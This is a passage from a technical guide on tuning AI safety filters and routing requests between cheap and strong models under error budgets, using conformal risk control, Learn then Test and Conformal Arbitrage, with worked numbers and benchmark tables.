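A filter also adds less protection when the model already refuses most harmful requests. If the model would answer only 5% of the 1,000 harmful requests, the filter can prevent at most 50 harmful answers. At the lower threshold, it would prevent about 47 of them if its mistakes were unrelated to the model's, and it would still block 1,980 harmless requests. It would probably prevent fewer than 47, since a well-disguised request can get past both the filter and the model.

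### Measured performance of filters

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial and open filters on five sets of attacks and five sets made up mostly of ordinary requests and requests that only look dangerous. It reported F1 scores, which combine false positives and false negatives into one number, where 1 is perfect. The table averages these scores over each group of five sets and gives the time each filter took per request on the attacks.

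| Filter | Attacks | Harmless requests | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Llama Guard | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Azure's filter rarely flagged harmless prompts but missed most of the attacks in several test sets. Bedrock's caught many more attacks but scored only 0.11 on one public set of everyday prompts. Enkrypt AI's filter had the highest average score on attacks of the systems tested. Kumar and colleagues, who ran the comparison, work at Enkrypt AI, so an operator should repeat it before relying on the results.

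An operator with a budget would also need separate miss and false-alarm rates, which an F1 score does not give. Each score describes a filter at a single threshold, and a different threshold might have changed the ranking.

### Small filters that defer to large ones

Large classifiers tend to make fewer mistakes than small ones but cost more to run. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore sends only the hard requests to the large classifier. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (2026) uses a cascade in which a small classifier decides the cases it is confident about and defers the rest. The study tested 18 classifiers on 10 benchmarks.

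A cascade of this kind depends on how trustworthy the small classifier's confidence is. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big| ,$$

where *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of predictions in group *b* and *N* is the total. If a classifier is 90% confident about a group of requests but right about only 70% of them, the gap for that group is 20 points.

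The 18 classifiers had calibration errors of 6% to 28%. Rescaling their confidence reduced the error to below 2.5% in most cases. Temperature scaling, the simplest method tested, divides the classifier's raw scores by a single number fitted on labelled examples. A cascade from a 2-billion-parameter classifier to an 8-billion-parameter one then came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy and cost 55% less. If cost is proportional to size, that saving implies that the small classifier passed about 20% of requests to the larger one.

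Temperature scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it cannot improve the trade-off between misses and false alarms within a single filter. But it makes the cut-off for deferring meaningful, so an operator who defers every request below 90% confidence is deferring roughly those on which the small classifier has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

Confident mistakes are harder to fix because the small classifier never defers them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts errors that classifiers make with more than 90% confidence and finds high rates of them in Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate filters in its tests. Overall accuracy can also hide a rise in misses. In the example above, a filter that blocked nothing would be 99% accurate.

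The share of cases a filter defers can also change with the requests it receives. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence cut-off at which a small filter would decide 80% of cases itself and defer the other 20%. On new benchmarks, a version trained for better calibration decided about three-quarters of cases. A version without that training decided only about two-fifths, so its operator would have paid for about three times as many deferrals as planned.

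### Reasoning effort

Many current models reason in text before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes the setting as a way to balance cost and capability, and says it was introduced as business customers worried about their AI bills. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, reasoning tokens are billed as output, and a model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. At the $50 per million output tokens listed on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, 500 reasoning tokens cost 2.5 cents and 20,000 cost $1.

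Increasing reasoning effort brings diminishing returns. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, and recommends starting Claude Fable 5.2 at the third, high. That level already provides most of the gain in capability, and the gains above it are uneven. Max often adds only a little over the level below it and costs more.

Tests by Kumar and colleagues show how extra reasoning can affect accuracy and speed. They used four general-purpose models as safety filters, with a simple prompt, a detailed one, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Each cell gives the average F1 scores on attacks and on harmless requests, followed by the seconds taken per attack.

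| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 / 0.97 / 1.0 | 0.86 / 0.96 / 1.5 | 0.85 / 0.96 / 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 / 0.97 / 0.4 | 0.82 / 0.97 / 0.6 | 0.88 / 0.91 / 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.87 / 0.94 / 2.2 | 0.88 / 0.93 / 4.5 | 0.92 / 0.93 / 8.6 |
| Mistral Large | 0.80 / 0.96 / 1.3 | 0.88 / 0.94 / 1.6 | 0.83 / 0.90 / 8.7 |

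Improving the instructions was often more efficient than adding reasoning. For GPT-4o, the detailed prompt improved the score on attacks by 0.07 and took less than half a second longer, while step-by-step reasoning more than tripled the time without improving the score further. With reasoning, Gemini caught more attacks but made more mistakes on harmless requests, and Mistral did worse on both. These models are old, and reasoning may help more in newer models trained specifically for it, but the results show that more reasoning does not always improve accuracy.

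Reasoning can also make a filter's threshold hard to tune. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a filter that reasons first were almost exactly 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those values changed almost nothing. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the filter kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

Switching models may save more money than changing the effort level. The prices on Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page start at $0.50 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5, compared with $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, so the same money buys 40 times as many output tokens from Haiku. Anthropic suggests using Haiku's top two effort levels only where tests show a gain, and comparing the results with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the next model up.

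An effort level doesn't cap spending. Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A separate limit on output tokens caps the cost of a request's output, but a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning returns no answer, and OpenAI still charges for the tokens.

### What customers can change

This section relies on providers' documentation for which settings customers control. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filter settings, as does Microsoft's *Configure content filters* for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes the settings for GPT-6 Astra.

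| Service | Customers can change | Fixed or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | Blocking levels for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content (off by default) | Filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data are always on |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Blocking levels for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm (medium by default) | Turning these filters off requires Microsoft's approval |
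| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Effort, at five levels | Thinking is always on |
| GPT-6 Astra | Effort, at five levels | Reasoning is always on, and token probabilities are unavailable |

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* adds that customers cannot disable Gemini's built-in protections against severe harms, such as cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Anthropic includes cybersecurity classifiers with Claude Opus 5, and its *Migration guide* says customers can have another model automatically retry a request that these classifiers refuse.

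The tutor and the hospital could share one Azure deployment, since Microsoft lets customers choose a filter configuration for each request and set different levels for prompts and answers. But each category has only three blocking levels, so the operator may have to leave part of a budget unused. Google returns numerical scores when its filters are on, so an operator can apply its own finer threshold, as long as it is stricter than the selected level. GPT-6 Astra does not provide token probabilities, so operators cannot use the token-level methods described earlier with it.

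Upgrades can change the operating point even when the operator keeps the same settings. A request that does not specify effort runs at high effort on Claude Opus 5 but at medium on Opus 5.5. The same effort level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5. Google doesn't update the configurable filter for a model version it has already released, but may change it for the next version.

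None of these settings guarantees a maximum error rate. "Medium" refers to a classifier's estimate of probability or severity, and the share of harmful answers that get past the filter depends on the product's traffic. An operator can measure that share on a sample, but a setting that meets a target on the sample may miss it on new requests. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026), settings chosen for meeting an accuracy target on calibration data missed it on new data in 41% to 47% of trials.

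## Calibrating a threshold to a risk budget

Operators usually tune a threshold by trying several values on labelled examples and keeping the loosest one that meets the target. That threshold barely meets the target on those examples, perhaps by luck, so it leaves no margin for sampling error and may miss the target on new requests.

*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) routed school mathematics problems between two models. Mixtral-8x7B answered when a score based on the text of the problem was high enough, and GPT-4, which cost about 25 times as much, answered the rest. The study allowed errors on at most 30% of the problems sent to Mixtral, counting only errors that GPT-4 would have avoided. The loosest threshold that met this limit on validation data had an error rate of 31.7% on the test problems. A rule that left a margin had an error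 rate of 28.0%, but it sent only 37% of problems to Mixtral, compared with 60% under the looser threshold. The study used only one split of the data, so these figures don't show how often ordinary tuning fails. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks and found that rules of thumb for when a model should abstain missed the target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

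### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for choosing a threshold that keeps the expected loss within a budget α. Suppose a system keeps a cheap model's answer if its confidence is above *t*, and otherwise defers to a Guardian. Raising the threshold makes this system more cautious, whereas a higher threshold in the safety filters described earlier let more through.

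The operator runs *n* labelled examples through both models and works out the loss L<sub>i</sub>(t) of each example *i* at every threshold. The loss could be 1 if the cheap model answers and makes an error that the Guardian would have avoided, and 0 otherwise. The method needs four things:

- Every loss lies between 0 and some maximum *B*.
- No example's loss rises as *t* rises.
- At the highest threshold, every example's loss is within α.
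- The examples and the next request are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same traffic satisfy this.

Write R̂(t) for the average loss on the *n* examples. The operator chooses the smallest *t* for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(t) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

The left-hand side is the average loss over *n* + 1 cases if the next request had the worst possible loss. If no threshold passes, the operator uses the highest one, which defers everything. That stays within the budget in this example because the loss counts only errors that the Guardian would have avoided. If the loss also counted the Guardian's harmful answers, even deferring every request might exceed the budget.

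With 0/1 losses, *B* is 1, and a threshold with *k* losses passes if (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α. If 400 examples give 48 losses at a threshold of 0.6, 39 at 0.7 and 22 at 0.8, the left-hand side is 12.2%, 9.98% and 5.7% respectively. With a budget of 0.10, the operator chooses 0.7. The rule allows at most 39 losses, because 40 would give 41/401, or 10.2%.

With 99 examples and a budget of 0.01, the condition is (*k* + 1)/100 ≤ 0.01, which holds only if there are no losses. With 98 examples, it fails even if there are no losses. In general, the operator needs at least 1/α − 1 examples before the cheap model can answer anything. For the homework tutor's budget of 2%, that is 49 examples. Overman and Bayati use this rule, with *B* = 1, to decide when one model should defer to another.

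### Why the expected loss stays within the budget

The proof compares the chosen threshold, t̂, with a threshold t⁺ that the operator cannot calculate because it depends on the next request's loss, L<sub>n+1</sub>(t). The threshold t⁺ is the smallest at which the average of all *n* + 1 losses is at most α.

The next loss is at most *B*, so the average of all *n* + 1 losses is at most the left-hand side of the rule. Any threshold that passes the rule therefore keeps that average within α, so t⁺ cannot be higher than t̂. Since losses never rise with the threshold, the next request's loss at t̂ is at most its loss at t⁺.

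The value of t⁺ depends on which *n* + 1 cases there are, but not on their order. By exchangeability, the next request is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at t⁺ is therefore the average of the *n* + 1 losses there, which is at most α by the definition of t⁺. Putting the two steps together,

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat t)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(t^{+})] \;\le\; \alpha .$$

The risk budget still holds when the confidence score is inaccurate, but the system defers more requests.

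The rule also keeps the expected loss close to the budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for independent examples, and losses that don't jump together at one threshold, the expected loss is at least α − 2*B*/(*n* + 1). With 400 examples and a 10% budget, this lower bound is 9.5%. They tested the rule on a model that outlines polyps in gut images, with a 10% budget for the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

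### One calibration set instead of the average

That spread matters because the operator draws only one calibration set. Conformal risk control limits the average loss over all the sets the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold whose expected loss exceeds the budget for as long as the operator uses it.

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, make a stronger promise. Write R(t) for the expected loss on new requests at a fixed threshold. They choose t̂ so that

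$$\Pr\big(R(\hat t) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. With δ = 0.10, at least 90% of calibration sets give a threshold that really is within the budget. To achieve this, the operator calculates an upper confidence bound on the loss at each threshold. The operator then picks the smallest threshold such that the bound is below α there and at every higher threshold.

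For 0/1 losses, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. After *k* losses in *n* examples, the bound is the rate *u* at which a result this good or better would have probability δ:

$$\Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(n,u) \le k\big) = \delta .$$

If there are no losses, this simplifies to *u* = 1 − δ<sup>1/n</sup>. For 99 examples without a loss and δ = 0.10, *u* is 2.3%. The operator therefore cannot certify a 1% budget with 90% confidence, although conformal risk control would accept the threshold. Certifying 1% at that confidence takes 230 examples with no losses.

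Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound by adding a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) to the observed rate. It applies to any loss between 0 and 1 but does not account for how much the losses vary. The table compares the rules for 400 examples and a budget of 10%. It assumes 0/1 losses, no ties between confidence scores, and a cheap model that would exceed the budget if it answered everything.

| Rule | Losses allowed | Average loss rate on new requests | Chance that the chosen threshold's true rate is above 10% |
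|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate within the budget | 40 | 10.2% | 54% |
| Conformal risk control | 39 | 9.98% | 48% |
| Exact binomial bound, δ = 0.10 | 31 | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding's bound, δ = 0.10 | 18 | 4.7% | Below 0.01% |

Conformal risk control allows one fewer loss than ordinary tuning here. This brings the average loss rate within the budget, but almost half of calibration sets still give a threshold whose loss rate exceeds it. The correction has a larger effect when there are fewer examples. With 20 examples, ordinary tuning allows two losses and has an average loss rate of 14.3% on new requests, while conformal risk control allows one and averages 9.5%.

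More examples also narrow the spread around the average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 examples for most purposes, since a 10% error target then typically gives a true rate between 8% and 12%. A smaller budget needs more examples because the spread is larger relative to the budget. With 1,000 examples, the tutor's true rate would have a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points, over a fifth of its 2% budget, according to the variance formula α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2) in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Conformal risk control would allow the tutor 19 losses in those 1,000 examples, while the exact binomial bound would allow 13.

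When losses never rise with the threshold, searching over a thousand thresholds carries the same risk of error as a single test. At the borderline threshold, the true loss is exactly α. The operator can choose a looser threshold only if the confidence bound at the borderline falls below α, which happens with probability at most δ.

### Errors among accepted answers

Both guarantees so far concern the loss over all requests. If the cheap model answers 10 of 100 requests and gets 2 wrong, the error rate is 2% over all requests but 20% among accepted answers. The system therefore meets a 5% budget on the first measure but far exceeds it on the second. The 20% is the relevant figure for a nurse reading an answer from the cheap model.

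The error rate among accepted answers can also rise when the operator raises the threshold. Suppose the cheap model now answers only five requests, and both errors are among them. The error rate over all requests stays at 2%, while the rate among accepted answers doubles to 40%. Conformal risk control requires losses that never rise with the threshold, so its basic guarantee doesn't cover the rate among accepted answers.

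Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, rewrites the requirement as an average over all requests:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{accepted and wrong}\} - \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{accepted}\}\big] \le 0 .$$

At α = 0.10, each accepted error adds 0.9 and each accepted correct answer subtracts 0.1, so the system needs at least nine correct answers for every error. In the example above, two errors and eight correct answers give 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, which fails because the total is above zero. This version is easier to analyse, but it can still rise with the threshold.

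The exact binomial bound also works for accepted answers if the operator counts only the examples that the cheap model accepts. At δ = 0.10, the bound is 45% for 2 errors in 10 accepted answers and about 22% for 200 errors in 1,000. A large calibration set therefore gives little assurance if the system accepts only a few of its examples. In its tests, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 examples.

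Uddin and Bauer used this bound to get their 28.0%. They chose the lowest threshold at which the bound was within the budget, which is safe only if the true error rate keeps falling as the threshold rises. In their data, this held for more than 99% of the steps up to the chosen threshold. That is reassuring, but it covers only two datasets, and they note that a stricter search avoids the assumption.

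Some budgets for accepted answers are out of reach without a lot of deferral. Suppose the cheap model's average error is μ, and that it answers a share *a* of requests with an error of at most α. Even if it would have got every deferred request wrong, μ cannot exceed α*a* + (1 − *a*). The share deferred must therefore be at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha} .$$

In one of Kotte's tests, a 72-billion-parameter model extracted names from text with an average error of 24%. To reach 10%, it would have to defer at least 15.6% of inputs, no matter how good its confidence scores or how large the calibration set. Kotte tried to certify thresholds in 716 configurations of models, datasets and scores. At strict targets, the most successful of three bounds certified only 80. High average error explains many of the failures. An operator can measure average error first, with little effort, and avoid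 calibrating a system that cannot meet its risk budget.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* handles losses that rise and fall, and systems with several settings to choose at once. It treats the search as a series of hypothesis tests:

1. The operator lists the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, the operator calculates a p-value, which limits the chance of a result this good if the true loss were above α. For *k* losses of 0 or 1 in *n* examples, the p-value is Pr(Binomial(*n*, α) ≤ *k*).
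3. The operator certifies settings with small enough p-values, using a correction that keeps the chance of certifying even one bad setting below δ.

Searching over 20 settings gives up to 20 chances to certify one that exceeds the risk budget, so the Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of settings. With 400 examples, a 10% budget and δ = 0.10, each setting needs a p-value of at most 0.005, which allows up to 24 losses, compared with 31 without the correction.

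Fixed-sequence testing avoids that penalty. The operator puts the settings in order, usually from the most cautious to the loosest, and tests each at the full δ until one fails. The procedure can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. The operator must choose the order without using the calibration data, but can use a separate set of examples to choose it. The order affects how many good settings the operator finds, but not whether the guarantee holds.

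A fixed sequence can still miss good settings if the order is poor. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) calibrates settings that make a language model generate text faster. Some settings with a very strict threshold of 0.99 were both slower and riskier than the reference, so a fixed sequence could fail on one of them and stop before reaching better settings. The paper instead relies mainly on Holm's method, which is less conservative than Bonferroni and needs no preset order.

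The guarantee covers all the certified settings together, so the operator can pick the cheapest or fastest of them without a further correction. An operator can also set several budgets, using the largest of a setting's p-values as its overall p-value. The tutor's operator could search for a pair of filter and deferral thresholds that limits both harmful answers and over-refusal. The method also suits choosing the strength of a steering vector, since stronger steering can make a model less safe. If the procedure certifies no setting, the operator needs a better model, more examples or a looser budget.

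### Conformal risk control for losses that can rise

Conformal risk control can fail badly when the loss rises and falls as the threshold changes. Suppose there are 100 calibration examples, a 10% budget and many thresholds. Each threshold has a true error rate of 20%, except the last, which is safe because it defers everything. Suppose also that errors at different thresholds are independent. The rule accepts a threshold with nine or fewer errors, which happens at any given unsafe threshold 0.23% of the time. With ten unsafe thresholds, the system nearly always defers everything, and the expected loss is about 0.5%. With 1,000, the rule accepts at least one unsafe threshold in 90% of calibration sets, and the expected loss is 18%.

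Real thresholds share most of their accepted answers, so their luck is much more alike than this. But the example, a version of one that Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) analyse in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, shows how a finer search can break the guarantee. They prove that with *m* candidate thresholds and independent examples, the expected loss exceeds α by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{B}{2\sqrt{2n\log(2m)}} ,$$

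provided that the last threshold's expected loss is within α. An operator can subtract this amount from the budget before applying the usual rule, as long as the last threshold meets the reduced budget. For 100 thresholds, the amount is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.8 with 10,000. The tutor, with its 2% budget, would have almost nothing left even with 10,000 labelled examples.

Another remedy, from the original paper on conformal risk control, is to replace each example's loss at *t* with its highest loss at *t* or any higher threshold. The new loss never rises as *t* increases, so the proof applies again, but the resulting threshold can be very cautious.

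Aldirawi and colleagues compared these methods on a model that lists the objects in photographs. The loss combined missed objects with a penalty for long lists, and the budget was 0.33. Over 3,000 random splits, the unmodified rule exceeded the budget on test data 48% of the time. Replacing the losses reduced that rate to about 2%, but the average list grew from 5.1 objects to 12.6. Subtracting the margin reduced the rate to about 1%, and lists averaged 8.7 objects.

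The 48% is less serious than it looks, because the unmodified rule's average loss was close to 0.33 and the rule exceeds its budget about half the time even with well-behaved losses, as in the table above. The margin method's guarantee is also in doubt here, because the last threshold had a measured loss of about 0.32, above the reduced budget of about 0.29 given by the paper's formula.

Angelopoulos instead asks how stable the choice of threshold is. The operator leaves out each example in turn, chooses a threshold from the rest, and measures how much the left-out example's loss exceeds its loss at a reference threshold chosen from all the data. If the average increase is at most β and the expected loss at the reference threshold is at most α − β, then the expected loss on the next request is at most α. For losses that never rise, β is zero, which gives the original result.

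In a test with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among accepted predictions, the estimated β was only 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without a correction and just above it with one. Learn then Test was much more conservative, as expected from its stronger guarantee. Angelopoulos estimates β by resampling the calibration data and has no proof that the estimate is reliable.

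Other recent methods make similar compromises. *LEC* (2025) limits the expected error among accepted answers, on the grounds that high-probability bounds are often too conservative. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) requires the observed error to be acceptable at the chosen threshold and every stricter one, but its guarantee holds only as the number of examples approaches infinity. The resampling method in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) has the same limitation. Learn then Test is probably still the best choice for an operator who has a few hundred examples and a loss that can rise, and who needs assurance about one particular threshold.

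## Conformal Arbitrage: routing between two models under a budget

Conformal risk control works with any system whose loss never rises as its threshold rises. Overman and Bayati built such a system from two existing models and presented it at NeurIPS 2025. In Conformal Arbitrage, a model called the Primary receives each request first and answers if it scores one option clearly above the rest. Otherwise, a second model, the Guardian, decides. An operator would pair a cheap Primary with a more accurate Guardian to save money, or a helpful Primary with a cautious Guardian to limit harm. The Guardian can also be a fixed rule or a person. The method calls the Primary once per request and the Guardian at most once.

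### How the system decides

Every request has to come with a list of possible answers, such as the options in a quiz question or several drafts of a reply. The Primary gives each option *a* a score *p*(*x*, *a*). The system keeps the options that score within *t* of the highest:

$$C_t(x) = \Big\{\, a : p(x,a) \ \ge\ \max_{a'} p(x,a') - t \,\Big\} .$$

If this candidate set contains one option, the system returns it. If it contains several, the Guardian chooses among them.

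Suppose the homework tutor gets a four-option science question, and *t* is 0.40. The Primary scores the options 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. The cut-off is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, and only the first option is above it, so the tutor gives that answer. On a harder question, the scores are 0.50, 0.35, 0.08 and 0.07. The cut-off is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, so the first two options go to the Guardian. If the third option is correct, deferring doesn't help, because the Guardian chooses only between the first two.

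The Primary can also give a wrong answer a high score. Suppose it scores the options 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and the second is correct. At *t* = 0.40, the tutor gives the wrong answer without deferring to the Guardian. The correct option enters the candidate set only when *t* reaches 0.84. At that threshold, the system would also defer the first question, which the Primary may well have got right. If the Primary makes many such mistakes, the operator must therefore pay for many unnecessary deferrals to catch them.

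### How calibration sets the threshold

Write *g*(*x*, *a*) for the Guardian's score. The loss on a request is the Guardian's best score overall minus its best score within the candidate set:

$$L(t) = \max_{a} g(x,a) \;-\; \max_{a \in C_t(x)} g(x,a) .$$

Raising *t* can only add options to the set, so the loss never increases. Once the set contains every option, the loss is zero. The system therefore meets the conditions for conformal risk control if scores are between 0 and 1 and the calibration examples and future requests are exchangeable.

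In their main accuracy tests, Overman and Bayati set the Guardian's score to 1 for its top option if that option was correct, and to 0 for everything else. The loss is then 1 when the Guardian's top option is correct but the candidate set excludes it, and 0 otherwise.

To calibrate with this loss, the operator sorts a list of distances, one for each calibration question. If the Guardian gets the question right, the distance is the Primary's score for its highest-scoring answer minus its score for the correct answer. This is 0.84 for the confident mistake above, and 0 whenever the Primary's highest-scoring answer is correct. If the Guardian gets the question wrong, the distance is set to 0 because the question never counts as a loss. A question counts as a loss if its distance is greater than *t*.

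Suppose there are ten calibration questions, with distances of 0.84, 0.62, 0.35, 0.12 and six zeros, and the budget is 30%. The rule allows *k* losses if (*k* + 1)/11 ≤ 0.30, so it allows at most two. The smallest threshold *t* with only two losses is 0.35, the third-largest distance. With 400 questions and a budget of 10%, the rule allows at most 39 losses, so *t* is the 40th-largest distance.

A correct answer from the Primary does not reduce the loss when the Guardian would have been wrong, so overall accuracy usually falls by less than the budget allows.

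### The optimality theorem

Overman and Bayati also prove a theorem about how well the calibrated threshold performs on the primary metric. Write R(t) for the expected loss and U(t) for the expected value of the primary metric, and suppose that both fall as *t* rises. The best threshold within the budget is then simply the lowest one that meets it. According to the theorem, the calibrated threshold t̂ does almost as well on average:

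$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{t\,:\,R(t)\le\alpha} U(t) \;-\; U(\hat t)\Big] = O(1/n) .$$

In other words, the average shortfall shrinks at least in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of calibration examples grows.

The comparison covers only different thresholds on the same scores from the same Primary. A router that also used the question's topic, or ran the Primary twice and checked whether its answers agreed, might do much better.

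The proof also wrongly applies limits on the average loss over all calibration sets to each set separately. Conformal risk control guarantees only that this average lies between α − 2*B*/(*n* + 1) and α. If the limits held for each set, then with 400 examples and a largest possible loss *B* of 1, every fitted threshold would have a true loss between the budget and half a percentage point below it. But in the earlier comparison with 400 examples, almost half of calibration sets gave a threshold whose true loss was over the budget.

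The experiments show the same problem. In the TruthfulQA tests described below, changing the budget by half a percentage point moved the average threshold by only 0.01 to 0.02. If the proof were right, fitted thresholds would stay about that close to the ideal one. But across 30 calibration sets of 400 questions, the fitted thresholds had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07. These sets all came from the same 684 questions and overlapped heavily, so independent sets would probably vary more.

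The theorem's conclusion can fail under its own assumptions. Suppose the primary metric is flat up to the ideal threshold and falls steadily beyond it. A threshold that is too low gains nothing, while one that is too high loses in proportion to its error, which typically shrinks like 1/√*n*. The average shortfall then also shrinks like 1/√*n*, which is slower than 1/*n*. For *n* = 400, 1/√*n* is 0.05, while 1/*n* is 0.0025.

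If both curves are smooth, thresholds that are too low roughly offset those that are too high, and the faster rate can hold. But the gains from low thresholds come from calibration sets that exceed the budget, so an operator should not count them as successes.

This makes the cost less predictable than the theorem implies. On TruthfulQA with a 10% budget, the cost per 1,000 questions averaged $0.407 with a standard deviation of $0.026. The guarantee on the guardrail metric, which comes from conformal risk control, is unaffected.

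### Cost against accuracy

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Overman and Bayati used 684 of them, each with four options and one correct answer. The Primary was GPT-4.1-nano and the Guardian was GPT-4.1, which cost about 19 times as much per question. Both models rated every option from 0 to 1, and the researchers rescaled each set of ratings to add up to 1. In each of 30 trials, they calibrated on 400 randomly chosen questions and tested on the other 284.

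The last column compares accuracy with that of a coin flip between the two models at the same average cost.

| System | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Average *t* | Deferred | Gain over random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 55.9% | $0.032 | – | 0% | – |
| α = 0.25 | 62.1% | $0.188 | 0.28 | 28% | −1.1 points |
| α = 0.20 | 67.2% | $0.234 | 0.40 | 34% | +1.9 |
| α = 0.15 | 71.4% | $0.302 | 0.53 | 45% | +2.9 |
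| α = 0.10 | 76.6% | $0.407 | 0.71 | 62% | +3.1 |
| α = 0.05 | 80.6% | $0.521 | 0.87 | 79% | +1.6 |
| Guardian alone | 83.3% | $0.620 | – | 100% | – |

At α = 0.10, the system cost 34% less than the Guardian alone and was 6.7 percentage points less accurate, within the 10-point budget. Reaching the same 76.6% accuracy by routing at random between the two models would cost about $0.476, so routing by confidence saved about 15%. At α = 0.25, random routing was the better choice.

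These gains are modest because GPT-4.1-nano was often confidently wrong. At α = 0.10, the Primary answered alone only when its top answer outscored the next by more than about 0.71, and the system deferred 62% of questions. The gains are also uncertain. Every trial reused the same 684 questions, so the variation between trials doesn't show how much the gains would change on new questions.

The budget also permits many errors among the answers that the Primary gives alone. At α = 0.10, the Primary answered 38% of questions without the Guardian. If all the permitted losses fell on those questions, the Primary would get about a quarter of them wrong that the Guardian would have gotten right. An operator who shows users which model answered would need a separate limit on errors among the answers the Primary gives alone.

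The number of calibration questions had little effect on the results on average. With 300, 400 and 500 questions, accuracy at α = 0.10 was 75.7%, 76.6% and 76.5%, and the cost stayed close to $0.40.

Overman and Bayati also tried calibrating on the Guardian's own confidence scores, which needs no labelled answers because the loss depends only on the two models' scores. However, the budget then limits the loss of Guardian confidence, which may differ from the loss of accuracy. On TruthfulQA, accuracy at α = 0.10 was 77.1% for $0.414, about the same as before. At α = 0.25, it fell from 62.1% to 59.8%.

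### Letting the Guardian see every option

In the standard method, the Guardian chooses only from the candidate set. Overman and Bayati also tested a version in which the Guardian receives all four options whenever the system defers.

| Budget | Candidate set only | All options |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 62.1% for $0.188 | 68.7% for $0.206 |
| α = 0.20 | 67.2% for $0.234 | 71.3% for $0.247 |
| α = 0.15 | 71.4% for $0.302 | 74.1% for $0.313 |
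| α = 0.10 | 76.6% for $0.407 | 78.5% for $0.421 |
| α = 0.05 | 80.6% for $0.521 | 81.2% for $0.525 |

Showing all the options was better here. With the full list, the system reached 71.3% accuracy for $0.247, compared with 71.4% for $0.302 with the restricted list. The gain over random mixing rose to between 2.0 and 5.2 points and was positive at every budget.

The true difference in cost may be even smaller. Overman and Bayati estimated, rather than measured, how much shorter the Guardian's prompts became with fewer options. They assumed that half of each prompt shrinks in proportion to the list, so a prompt with two of four options counts as 75% of its full length. They call this conservative, but the fixed instructions take up much of the prompt, so removing two short options probably shortens it by less than a quarter.

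The version with all options could also be cheaper than these results suggest, because it reused thresholds calibrated for the restricted list. Those thresholds allow for the correct answer being missing from the Guardian's list, which can no longer happen. At α = 0.25, accuracy was only 14.6 points below the Guardian's, leaving over ten points of the budget unused. An operator could recalibrate, counting a loss only when the Primary answers alone and is wrong where the Guardian would have been right. The system would then defer fewer questions, and the guarantee would still hold because this loss also never rises with *t*.

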